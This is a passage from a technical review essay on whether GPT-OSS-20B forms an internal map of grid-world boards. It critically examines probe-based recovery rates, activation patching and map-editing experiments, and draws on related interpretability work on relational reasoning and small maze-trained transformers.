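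Another approach is to copy activations between runs. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this for arithmetic, copying the activation of a single reasoning token into a run in which the model answers without reasoning, and measuring whether its answers improve. In the grid world, the copied activation would come from just after the reasoning, and the receiving run would have the same board but no reasoning text from which the model could read the move. If the agent then made the move it had chosen with reasoning, the activation would contain the move in a form the model can use. A failure would be less informative, because when Arghal and colleagues patched activations at these tokens one layer at a time, the move never changed.

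## Whether the decoded map is what the model believes

A wrong move can come from a false picture of the grid, bad planning or a different goal. To look for mistakes caused by a false picture, Arghal and colleagues check whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right on its decoded map.

### Testing moves against the map

At every step of an episode, Arghal and colleagues use the general MLP probe to decode a map from layer 15 before the model reasons. They keep one agent and one goal, each in its most probable cell. They compute the shortest paths on this map and check whether the agent's move lies on one of them. They repeat the check on the true grid.

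The recovery rate is the share of moves that are optimal on the decoded map, among those that are wrong on the true grid. "Agreement" is supposed to be the share of all moves that are optimal on both the true grid and the decoded map.

| Boards | Optimal on true grid | Optimal on decoded map | "Agreement" | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 42.4% |
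| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100% | 94.6% | 98.6% | – |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 57.6% | 37.4% |

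Averaged over the five sizes, 82.5% of moves are optimal on the decoded map, and the recovery rate is 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent's moves broadly fit its internal picture of the board, and that a substantial share of its failures come from errors in that picture rather than the lack of a goal. On their conference poster, they go slightly further and call imperfect beliefs the better explanation for many apparent failures.

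A good reason to take the result seriously is that the probe learned from the true contents of boards and never from the agent's moves. If its mistakes still match the agent's, both sets of mistakes may come from errors in the activations.

### What the map adds to the true grid

Assuming that the agent knows the true grid predicts its moves better than using the decoded map. On average, 86.9% of moves are optimal on the true grid, 4.4 points more than on the decoded map. The decoded map does better in only one row of the table, at density 0.4, by 1.1 points.

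The recovery rate doesn't show this because it counts only moves that are wrong on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse recovery rate, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that are optimal on the true grid. It is 86.6% on 7×7 boards and 61.1% on 15×15 boards. Together, the two rates show what an observer would gain and lose by using the decoded map, though the paper does not include this calculation.

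On 7×7 boards, 2.7 of every 100 moves the model makes are wrong on the true grid, and 48.3% of those, or 1.3 moves, are optimal on the decoded map. But 9.9 of every 100 are wrong on the map, and 86.6% of those, or 8.6 moves, are optimal on the true grid. An observer who predicted the model's moves from the map instead of the true grid would therefore gain 1.3 correct predictions and lose 8.6. On 15×15 boards, the gain is 12.8 and the loss is 13.1, so the map is about as good a guide to the model's moves as the true grid.

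The first table is enough to work out the split for the other sizes. The next table gives it per 100 moves, rounded to whole numbers.

| Board | Optimal on both | True grid only | Decoded map only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 89 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9×9 | 86 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 11×11 | 66 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| 13×13 | 65 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| 15×15 | 66 | 13 | 13 | 8 |

The 11×11 boards have the highest recovery rate of any size, but they also have the most moves that the true grid explains and the decoded map does not.

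The "Agreement" column in the first table can't be the share of moves that are optimal on both grids, as the paper describes it. That share can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, but the column's figure does in nine of the 11 rows. At density 0, for example, agreement is 98.6%, although only 94.6% of moves are optimal on the decoded map. The split above implies that about 74% of moves are optimal on both grids on average, compared with the published 84%. The column may instead count positions where the two grids share at least one optimal move, which would fit every row.

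Another inconsistency is that, for full mazes, the recovery rate implies that 53% of moves are optimal on both grids, while the reverse rate implies 46%. The published averages for density may therefore weight the boards differently from one column to the next. For 7×7 and 15×15 boards, the two rates imply percentages within 0.2 points of each other.

The results on empty boards are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the model acts on its decoded map. The model made no mistakes on these boards, yet 5.4% of its moves are wrong according to the map. If the model believed the map, these moves would be errors given its beliefs, and all of them would have turned out right by luck. It is much more likely that the model had correct information that the map lacks.

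The model could have obtained that information later, because it can still read the board while it reasons. The map could accurately record a vague first impression that the model corrects by rereading the board. In that case, the map would not show what the model believes when it moves.

The map also cannot explain why the agent errs on one run but not the next. The activations before reasoning depend only on the prompt, so the same cell of the same board always gives the same map. The agent's moves still vary between runs, and in the behavioural tests they varied more on larger and denser boards.

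Suppose the model correctly chooses UP on nine runs and wrongly chooses LEFT on the tenth. If only LEFT is optimal on the decoded map, the map explains the one mistake but not the nine correct moves. If both moves are optimal on the map, it gives the model no reason to prefer UP, and an even split would fit it better than nine to one. If the model forms a false picture before reasoning, its mistakes should recur from run to run, so it would help to report recovery separately for repeated and occasional mistakes.

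### How often a wrong move fits an unrelated map

A recovery rate of 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would be optimal on a map unrelated to the agent. Arghal and colleagues do not report this chance level, but a rough estimate is possible.

Take an empty room with m cells on each side inside its outer wall, and put the agent and the goal in two different cells at random. UP is optimal exactly when the goal is in a higher row. The goal is in a different row with probability m/(m + 1), and that row is above the agent half the time. The chance that UP is optimal is therefore

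m / (2(m + 1))

Each of the other three moves has the same chance of being optimal, which is 42% on a 7×7 board (m = 5) and 46% on a 15×15 board (m = 13). In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is optimal, so the chance is 25%.

An agent moving at random would therefore have a recovery rate of between 25% and 46% on unrelated maps. GPT-OSS-20B's rate on 9×9 boards, 42.4%, is about what unrelated empty rooms would give, and its rate on 7×7 boards is only seven points higher than unrelated empty rooms would give. These two rates are also based on few mistakes, since the model is wrong on fewer than one move in 20. On the three larger board sizes, the rate is 14 to 29 points higher than for unrelated empty rooms, so the maps there have some connection to the mistakes.

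The connection might only be that the maps show roughly where the agent and the goal are. Consider the small invented board again:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #
2 # _ # # #
3 # _ A _ #
4 # # # # #
```

The correct move is LEFT. A model that headed straight for the goal would choose UP, into a wall, or RIGHT, into a dead end. Both moves would be optimal on a map that places the agent and goal correctly but omits the inner walls, and the decoded maps may well omit many of them. Such a map would predict the mistake whether the model didn't know about the walls or knew about them and failed to plan around them. If the probe failed to decode walls that the model had represented, a planning failure would look like a false belief.

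To get a proper chance level, the researchers could score the agent's wrong moves on maps decoded from other boards of the same size and density, then subtract the result from the recovery rate. A second baseline, an empty room with the agent and the goal in their true positions, would show how much of the recovery depends only on the goal's direction. Any further recovery would have to come from what the decoded map shows about walls, or from errors in its positions that match the agent's own errors.

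Another control compares the mistake the agent made with the other mistakes it could have made from the same cell. Suppose 60% of the agent's actual mistakes are optimal on the decoded map. If 60% of the wrong moves it didn't make are also optimal there, the map doesn't help explain its choice. If only 20% of them are, the map contains information about the agent's errors.

### Maps with several possible positions

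Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map predicts moves less well than the true grid because it uses only one cell for the agent and one for the goal. When the probe is unsure, the agent may be heading for a cell near the chosen one. They repeat the test with the three, five or ten most probable positions. The moves then fit the decoded maps more often than they fit the true grid across board sizes and densities, except on empty boards, where every move is optimal on the true grid and the decoded maps can at most match it. They interpret this as the agent planning over a range of plausible boards.

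If a move counts whenever it is optimal for at least one candidate, adding candidates can never lower the score. On k unrelated maps, each with probability p of making a given move optimal, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.45, roughly the figure for an empty room, this is 83% for three maps, 95% for five and 99.7% for ten. Real candidate maps tend to be similar to one another, so their scores should rise more slowly as more are added, but they would rise even if the maps had no connection to the agent's choices.

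In an open area, the test can be impossible to fail with only two candidates. If the agent is at (3,3) and the goal could be at (2,2) or (4,4), UP and LEFT are optimal for one candidate and DOWN and RIGHT for the other, so any move the agent makes fits one of them.

A fairer test would turn the candidates into a forecast. Let p_i be the probability of candidate board i, and let π_i(a) be the probability of move a for an agent that chooses at random among the optimal moves on that board. The forecast for the agent's move is

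P(a) = Σ p_i π_i(a)

If the two candidates above are equally likely, every move gets a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Scoring the forecast by the probability it gave to the agent's actual moves would reward a map for uncertainty only where the agent was unpredictable. The true grid should be allowed the same uncertainty, for example by letting the goal be one cell away from its true position. If the decoded maps still gave better forecasts, the case that the agent plans under uncertainty would be much stronger.

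### Habits and useless keys

Mistakes can also come from habits. *Introducing Project Telos* considers whether a preference for certain directions might explain some of the observed errors. An agent that habitually moves right could make mistakes without any false belief, yet many of those mistakes would still look optimal on unrelated maps.

The tests with reflected and rotated boards seem to address this. Arghal and colleagues paired each of 300 boards with a transformed version and compared the agent's success and accuracy within each pair. They used a signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences tend to be in one direction. No transformation had a significant effect, and the lowest of the eight p-values was 0.18. They conclude that the agent's behaviour is driven by task-relevant information rather than incidental features of particular boards.

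However, this test could miss even an extreme habit. An agent that always moved RIGHT would do well when the goal was on the right and badly on the reflection of that board, but a random set contains about as many boards with the goal on the left, where reflection would help the agent by the same amount. If the program that generates the boards has no preferred direction, the expected average difference between boards and their reflections is zero for any agent. Comparing accuracy on moves where only RIGHT is optimal with accuracy on moves where only LEFT is optimal would reveal a habit directly.

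On boards where a locked door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key, the agent reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. This is better evidence that the model pursues the goal, because an agent that only moved straight towards the goal would be unlikely to do this well.

When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent was still drawn to it. They also built a board with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key on the board and 75.5% without it.

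Arghal and colleagues say the key lowers success, but a four-point gap over 100 pairs of runs could easily be chance. The pickup rate suggests a preference for the route with the key, though they do not report how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent. If it did so two-thirds of the time anyway, the key did not affect its choice of route.

The prompt may explain part of the attraction. The paper gives a single prompt for all the key boards. This prompt describes how keys and doors work, and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that followed the prompt too closely, or wrongly believed there was a door, would fetch the key to reach the goal, whatever it had learned about keys in training.

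The decoded map could not distinguish these explanations, because the probe has no label for a key or a door. If the model represented the key as something to aim for, the probe might well label the key's cell "goal". Every step towards the key would then be optimal on the map and would count as recovered. The test would wrongly attribute those steps to a mistake about the goal's location, when the model was heading for the key. Adding key and door labels to the probe and decoding maps on these boards would show whether this happens.

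### Beliefs, desires and the same move

The key is another case in which a false belief is hard to tell from an unusual desire. The recovery test assumes throughout that the agent wants to reach G by a shortest path, and it attributes as much of the agent's behavior as it can to belief.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), gives reasons for attempting such explanations anyway. Chalmers argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in an AI system. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or want one to happen, and its behaviour should be very different in the two cases. Belief and desire are examples of propositional attitudes, which are ways a system can relate to a claim about the world. Chalmers would like researchers to build "thought loggers" that would list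 a system's attitudes as they change.

Chalmers's broad sense of "attitude" offers Arghal and colleagues their best philosophical defence. It includes map-like representations, because a map can be true or false even though it isn't built like a sentence, and it doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. So saying that GPT-OSS-20B represents the goal as being at (1,3) is a claim about how the system works and doesn't imply that it is conscious. Decoding a map at every step would produce a small thought log.

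Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents. Information means that the state correlates with something in the world, and use means that the state drives behaviour directed at that thing. Probes provide evidence of information. He notes the common objection that correlations are easy to find, and recommends combining probes with interventions on the activations. Comparing the model's moves with the decoded maps is an attempt to show use without intervening, but the two could match because both depend on the true board.

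Chalmers also expects any system with beliefs and desires to act, at least roughly, in ways it believes will bring about what it wants. An observer who knows the system's actions and desires can therefore infer something about its beliefs. Where a system gives different verdicts at different times, he suggests that it may have no stable belief, only judgments that depend on the context. A model that moves UP on some runs and LEFT on others from the same cell could be such a case.

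Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an observer can ever determine what a system desires. They argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property that can be measured, so a score shows only how well the observer's model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard use a mouse in a grid world for many of their examples. Matt MacDermott and colleagues had proposed that a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine removing the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so this measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. The test with ten candidate positions has a similar weakness, because a hypothesis that permits almost any move gains little support when the agent makes one of them.

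They also ask how specifically an observer should describe the goal. A mouse that goes for cheese may want that particular piece, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. GPT-OSS-20B may be trying to reach the goal, to reach it in the fewest steps, or to write the answer its training would have rewarded. All three can produce the same moves on an ordinary board. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow.

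Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes performed at chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but acknowledge that the limits of their probes could also explain the failure. The result has little bearing on decoded maps, because separately trained networks may arrange the same solution in different ways, whereas a map probe uses the activations of a single model whose arrangement is fixed.

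Their conceptual argument is harder to answer, but it leaves room for experiments like this one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. A grid world is especially suitable because the prompt names the goal and an algorithm can list the best moves. Researchers can also build boards where rival descriptions of the goal predict different moves, as they did with the useless key. But if a test assumes the goal from the start, the argument rules out concluding that the agent was seeking that goal because its move is optimal on the decoded map.

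### Standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements were written for representations of whether a sentence is true, but most of the reasoning also applies to maps.

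Accuracy requires the representation to be right where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend starting with such cases and looking for false beliefs only once the method works. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language by starting with remarks about rain and leaving monetary policy for later. In a grid world, the obvious cases to start with are the empty boards, where the model never goes wrong. The general probe's maps still conflict with 5.4% of the model's moves there, so it is too early to treat the probe's errors on crowded boards as the model's false beliefs. The probe trained only on 7×7 boards would be a better starting point because it places the goal much more precisely.

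A probe can be accurate without decoding what the model believes, because it may pick up something that merely coincides with the truth in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that classified common facts as true or false with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs fit together and do not depend on the wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same answer. A coherent map would have one agent and one goal, but the general probe labels several cells as the agent and several as the goal. Arghal and colleagues impose coherence afterwards by keeping only the most probable cell for each. A better test would use their transformed boards, which they used only to test behaviour.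 If the model represents the layout, the map decoded from a rotated board should be the original map rotated, including its mistakes.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. The general probe does well by this standard because it handles five board sizes and all wall densities. But the specialised probes produce different maps from the general probe's when given the same activations. At most one of two differing maps can be exactly what the model believes, and their disagreement measures how much the decoded map depends on the choice of probe.

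Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. GPT-OSS-20B receives each position in a fresh prompt, so it has no earlier belief to preserve. Stability would still be a useful check on the maps. The walls and the goal don't move during an episode, so if the decoded goal changes location as the agent takes a few steps, either the model's representation is unstable or the probe is unreliable.

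The last requirement, use, is that the model rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is hard to test for beliefs in general, because a model may use a true belief to inform or to deceive. The test is simpler in a grid world, where moving the goal changes the best move predictably. If an experimenter alters the activations so that the decoded goal moves from the agent's right to its left, but leaves the text unchanged, a model that uses the representation should move left instead of right.

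## Whether changing the activations changes the move

A probe can find the goal in a model's activations even if the model never uses that information to choose a move. Suppose s is 1 when the goal is to the agent's right and −1 when it is to the left, and an activation contains two copies of it:

h = (s, s)

Suppose the activations contain two numbers that both encode which side the goal is on, and later layers use only the second to choose RIGHT or LEFT. On ordinary boards the two numbers always agree, so a probe that reads the first will always identify the goal's side and predict every move. However, changing the first number would change the probe's answer but not the agent's move. To discover this, an experimenter has to make the two numbers differ.

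Activation patching does this by copying activations between runs. Researchers run the model on a source board and store its activations. They then run it on a target board and overwrite the activations at chosen positions and layers:

h_target(t, l) ← h_source(t, l)

Patching copies activations from the model's run on a source board into its run on another board, and the model computes everything else as usual. If it then makes the move it made on the source board, the copied activations affect its choice. Patching uses values the model produced on a real board, whereas setting units to zero, as Martorell did, can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the map.

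### The experiment on GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 boards that differ only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move is optimal on both boards of a pair, and the model had to choose an optimal move on each board before any patching. Poor navigation therefore can't explain a patch that fails. A smaller invented pair shows the idea:

```
Original board     Goal moved
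  0 1 2 3 4          0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #        0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #        1 # _ _ _ #
2 # _ # # #        2 # _ # # #
3 # _ A _ #        3 # _ A G #
4 # # # # #        4 # # # # #
```

Only LEFT is optimal on the first board and only RIGHT on the second. The boards differ in two cells, (1,3) and (3,3).

The researchers patched activations at four sites: all the board's tokens, only the tokens of the changed cells, the template tokens just before the reasoning, and those just after it. Their probes read from the last two sites. At each site, they patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately and then all layers at once, copying in both directions.

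Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, but patching all layers did. The move stayed the same in all 144 runs of a control where it should have. Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single tested layer holds the information behind the move. They think this information is probably spread over many layers, so a probe can read it but a narrow intervention can't easily change the move.

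The 456 runs would fit 19 pairs of boards, each tested in all 24 combinations of four sites, three layers and two directions, though the paper does not include this arithmetic. Each combination of site and layer would then have 38 runs, and no successes in 38 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

The experiment could also have missed partial effects, because the researchers report only whether the move changed. Suppose the log-odds of LEFT against RIGHT (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are 10, and a patch lowers them to 4. The patch removes most of the preference, but LEFT still has a probability of 98%. Reporting the log-odds would reveal such shifts.

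The patches at layer 23 may have been unable to change the move. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last if they are numbered from 0, as programmers usually do. The last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, not at later positions. Patching it at the board's tokens therefore could not affect the move, and neither could patching it at the template tokens, since other tokens come between them and the move. If layer 23 is the last, about a third of the 456 runs were bound to fail. Even if the numbering starts at 1, only one layer remains through which the patch could affect the move.

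The paper does not specify which layers the control covers. Single-layer patches did not change the move even when the two boards required different moves, so an unchanged move in the control adds little evidence for those patches. For all-layer patches, it would be useful evidence that overwriting so many activations does not disrupt the model.

### Two accounts of the successful patches

The paper's main text and appendix differ on where patching all layers worked. According to the main text, it worked only at the board's tokens and the token before the action. The appendix lists all four sites and then describes patching across all layers as "always effective", which would include the template tokens before the reasoning.

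The discrepancy between the appendix and the main text matters because the decoded maps come from those template tokens. If the appendix is right, patching three tokens made the model act on a different board from the one in its prompt, even though it could have reread the prompt while reasoning. That would be the best evidence in the study that the model uses a summary of the board stored at these positions. If the main text is right, the patch failed, and no intervention at the positions used to decode the pre-reasoning maps changed a move.

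The phrase "the token before the action" is also ambiguous. If it means the position where the model predicts the move, an all-layer patch must succeed, because the model computes the probabilities from the last vector at that position, and copying the vector copies the answer. But then a patch at layer 23 alone should have worked almost every time, and it never did. The phrase may instead refer to the template tokens after the reasoning. The result would then be more interesting, because the model would have to retrieve the new move from those tokens when it writes its answer.

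### Why patching the board at every layer must work

If changing the activations at the board's tokens changes the move, that is no evidence of a map. The invented pair of boards shows why, though this argument is not in the paper. Suppose an experimenter runs the model on the original board and replaces the activations at the two changed cells, from the model's input up to the last layer, with those from the second board.

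The text before (1,3) is the same in both prompts, so the activations there already match. At (1,3), the patch supplies the activations from the second board. The next tokens are the same in both prompts and attend to activations that now match the second board's, so the model computes the same vectors for them as it would on that board. The same reasoning applies at (3,3) and every later token. By the end of the prompt, the model is in the same state as if it had read the second board.

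An all-layer patch of the board is therefore a roundabout way of editing the prompt. The researchers had already checked that the model chooses an optimal move on the second board, so its move has to change, apart from randomness in its reasoning. This would happen whether the model navigates by a map, follows a rule of thumb or works out each step from the symbols. (If the patch starts after the first layer, later tokens can still read the old symbols in that layer, but almost everything else comes from the new board.)

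By the same argument, patching a single layer can work if the layer is early enough, so the single-layer failures don't rule out all such patches. Overwriting only the input vectors of the changed cells would have the same effect as patching every layer, since the model computes all the later vectors from them.

### Why the single-layer patches failed

By layer 7, attention may already have copied the old goal from the board into the residual streams of later tokens. A patch after layer 7 puts the new board into about two-thirds of the layers, because each later layer builds on the patched vectors, but it would not remove those copies. The model would then have had conflicting information about the goal, with the old information determining the move every time. This would fit the probe results, in which the agent and the goal were already detectable at layer 7.

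This explanation differs from Arghal and colleagues' suggestion that the information is spread over layers, because a few early layers could collect all the positions and later layers could just hold copies. To test this, an experimenter could patch the board's tokens at each layer in turn, starting from the input, and record the log-odds of the two moves. Losing the effect suddenly at one layer would suggest that later tokens collect the positions there, while a gradual loss would suggest that many layers contribute.

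It is also harder for the patches made before the reasoning to change the move, because they overwrite only three tokens in one layer and the model can still read the true board in the prompt.

The reasoning text might also explain the failures. If the researchers kept the reasoning text from the original run and it concludes that the agent should go LEFT, the model may copy LEFT from it. Neither the main text nor the appendix states whether they kept the original reasoning or let the model reason again after the patch. The instructions published with the code do not cover patching.

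The success of the all-layer board patches suggests that the model generated new reasoning. If the old text had stayed in place, the model would have had a board where the correct move is RIGHT and reasoning that ends in LEFT, and it would be surprising if its move always matched the board. When the patch is applied after the reasoning, however, some text must come before it. Unless the researchers replaced that text too, the model could still copy the old move from it.

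### Editing the decoded map

A more direct test of whether the agent uses the decoded map is to edit the map itself. On the original board above, this could work as follows:

1. Decode the map at the template tokens before the reasoning, and confirm that it shows the goal at (1,3).
2. Change the activation h in small steps that make the probe favour "goal" at (3,3) and "open" at (1,3), while keeping its labels for the other cells.
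3. When the decoded map shows the goal at (3,3), put the edited activation back into the model and let it reason and move.
4. Find the shortest path on the edited map, which starts with RIGHT, and check whether the agent takes it.

The second step increases the quantity

L(h) = log P(goal | h, 3, 3) + log P(open | h, 1, 3) + Σ log P(c_xy | h, x, y)

where the sum covers the other cells and c_xy is the label each had before the edit. Each step moves h in the direction in which L rises fastest.

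The test requires the MLP probe or a separate linear probe for each cell, because changing the activation cannot raise the score that Arghal and colleagues' linear probe gives "goal" at one cell more than at another.

A random edit of the same size to the activations would show whether any disturbance that large changes the move. The experimenter should also ask the model for the goal's row and its distance from the agent, since an edit that only makes the word RIGHT more likely would leave those answers unchanged.

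If the edit does not change the agent's move, the model may have reread the board. Blocking attention from later tokens to the board would force the model to rely on the template tokens. The experimenter would first have to check that the model can still navigate unedited boards with that attention blocked. If it can't, the template tokens do not hold enough of a map to navigate by.

A similar test on chatbots shows why a decoder can read a model's activations well without being useful for steering the model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to answer questions about what Llama-3.1-8B had inferred about a user, such as gender or country. One decoder read only layer 15 and another read all layers, and neither was clearly better at answering the questions. The researchers then changed the activations in 20 small steps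 to make the decoder give a different answer, and put the changed activations back into the model.

Edits made through the all-layer decoder shifted the model's own responses to match the new answer. Edits made through the layer-15 decoder also changed the decoder's answer, but the model's behaviour was much harder to shift. The two copies of s would produce the same pattern, because the editing procedure accepts any change that gives the decoder the new answer, and that change may be to a copy the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues' main probe also reads a single middle layer, so an edit made through it could fail to change the move even if the model acts on a representation of the board. Probes on every layer would make a fairer test.

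Choi and colleagues also made edits using a different method, which traces the components behind a particular behaviour, and the decoder predicted the effects of these edits without having been trained on them. A similar grid experiment could patch the board's tokens at successive early layers and record both the decoded map and the move. If some patches changed the decoded goal but not the move, the map could not be the only thing guiding the agent. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports interventions on the internal features of small transformers trained on mazes.

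### Combining activations from several prompts

Qin and colleagues' interventions on pretrained models are more revealing, though they used relational puzzles instead of grids. In a typical puzzle, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, and the model must give Carol's relation to Alice. They used 14 kinds of puzzle in four categories: family trees, orderings such as age, networks in which one thing promotes or inhibits another, and groups of equivalent items. They tested 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

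Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation without examples or special training, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers then looked for the structure that makes such inferences possible.

A mosaic experiment recombines activations recorded from two or more prompts, usually by swapping all the layers at one token position. Unlike ordinary patching, it holds the activations for the whole statement fixed while the model answers, so later tokens in the statement can't adjust to the swap. The mosaic can therefore be a state that no single prompt would produce, which lets the experiment distinguish between hypotheses that an all-layer patch of a board can't separate.

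In the first experiment, a second prompt introduces Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If the model stores a relation as a label on a person, the copied activations should include "has mother Daisy". If it stores a family structure and attaches names to it, Eve should take Beth's place as Alice's daughter.

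The models answered as if Alice were Eve's mother. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the swap did not change the second statement, about Beth and Carol. Qin and colleagues infer that the model represents the middle person as a single role in the whole structure and attaches the name to that role. Two separate mother–daughter pairs would not produce this result, because only the name "Beth" would link them, and the swap removed that name from the first pair. A simple record of word order would not produce it either.

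Names and roles also combine by addition. If a(n, s) is the activation for name n in role s, then approximately

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

Subtracting a name's activations in one role from its activations in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. The researchers calculated this difference from one set of prompts, then added it to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's in a new prompt. In most of the settings and models, the model then behaved as if the two people had swapped roles.

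### Links or coordinates

The next experiment is the most relevant to maps. A model could work out everyone's place in the family as it reads, as a traveller updates their position on a map after each turn. Or it could store each stated relation as a link between two people and combine the links only when a question requires it.

Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differ only in the first relation. Alice's daughter is Beth in the first prompt, and Alice's mother is Beth in the second. Both prompts then state that Beth's daughter is Carol, which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter in the first and her sister in the second. The researchers replaced the first prompt's activations for the second statement's relation and for Carol with those from the second prompt. The models should then have called Carol a sister if those activations contained her place in the whole family, or still a granddaughter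 if they contained only her link to Beth.

The answers generally matched the links. In some cases, most clearly in the family trees, they shifted towards the other answer and sometimes nearly reached it. The models therefore seem to store some combined information as well. Qin and colleagues do not know why this happens only for some questions.

They also found how the models retrieve the links between names and roles. One small set of key–value pairs leads from a name to its role, and a separate small set leads from a role to a name. Both sets are spread across many layers, which fits the failure of single-layer patches on GPT-OSS-20B.

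The researchers planted what they call "false memories" by editing one set, the pairs that lead from Alice's role to her name, using values from Daisy's prompt. The models still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree fits both answers. This is close to the test that the decoded maps still lack, because the researchers changed a specific part of a representation and correctly predicted which answers would change and which would not.

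### What links would mean for a grid

If language models store boards in the same way, they would record which cells are connected and work out a route only when needed. A probe might then recover the cells' contents, but the activations at the board's tokens would contain little information about whole routes or distances to the goal.

A mosaic could test this on the original board above. Opening the wall at (2,3) would give the agent a three-move path that starts with RIGHT, while the old path through the left column takes five. The experimenter would replace that cell's activations with those of an open cell and leave the rest of the board's unchanged. A model that combines links when choosing a move should take the shortcut and go RIGHT. A model that had stored each cell's distance to the goal would still have the old distances in row 3 and should go LEFT.

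A spatial version of the family experiment would test whether the model stores coordinates or links between objects. One prompt places a lamp to the right of a cup and a book above the lamp. The other differs only in placing the lamp to the left of the cup. If the activations for the statement about the book were copied from the second prompt into the first, a model that stores coordinates would place the book above and to the left of the cup, while one that stores links would still place it above and to the right.

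The results might differ for grids for several reasons. Arghal and colleagues' prompt numbers the rows and columns along the edges of the board, so the model doesn't have to build a global coordinate system. The prompt also gives the instructions to find a short route before the board, so a model could start planning while reading it, whereas the puzzles ask their question after stating the relations. The boards can also be much larger, with up to 225 cells, compared with three people and two stated links in the puzzles.

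GPT-OSS-20B also reasons at length before it moves, whereas Qin and colleagues measured answers that models gave immediately. They suggest that a model may rebuild its map as it reasons, since each reasoning token adds activations that the model can use when it processes later tokens. They did not test grids or GPT-OSS-20B, so it is unknown whether the model stores a board as links, as coordinates or in some other form.

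## Transformers trained only on grids and mazes

OpenAI has not published the text that GPT-OSS-20B was trained on, so even if the model has a map, outsiders can't tell which training data produced it. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers only on grids or mazes. They can then vary the training data and check when a map appears.

### Random walks and shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues trained three models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The grids are 4×4 with no walls. Each cell has a random two-letter name, and the text describes a walk by alternating names and directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change with every grid, so a model must infer each name's location from the walk.

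| Model | Text it receives | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk model | A random walk of 120 steps | Every step of the walk |
| Path model | A walk that visits all 16 cells once, then a start and a goal | Only the shortest path |
| Hybrid | A random walk of 10 to 50 steps, then a start and a goal | Only the shortest path |

The hybrid is the path model after further training. It is meant to combine both kinds of experience, but it never learns to predict a random walk because the researchers counted only its errors on the path.

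To look for a map, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict a cell's coordinates from the activation at its name. In the random-walk model, the probe's R² rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8 of 12. Its directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles, as they would be on a real map. In the last two layers, the cells' activations grouped by the moves each cell allows, so the four central cells were together. Arghal and colleagues propose a similar order for GPT-OSS-20B, in which the layout is clearest in the middle layers and later layers shift to choosing a move.

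The other two models showed no such clear layout. But the researchers report probe scores only for the random-walk model. For the others, they rely on plots of the few directions in which the activations vary most, and these plots could miss a map stored along less prominent directions.

### When the movement history stops mattering

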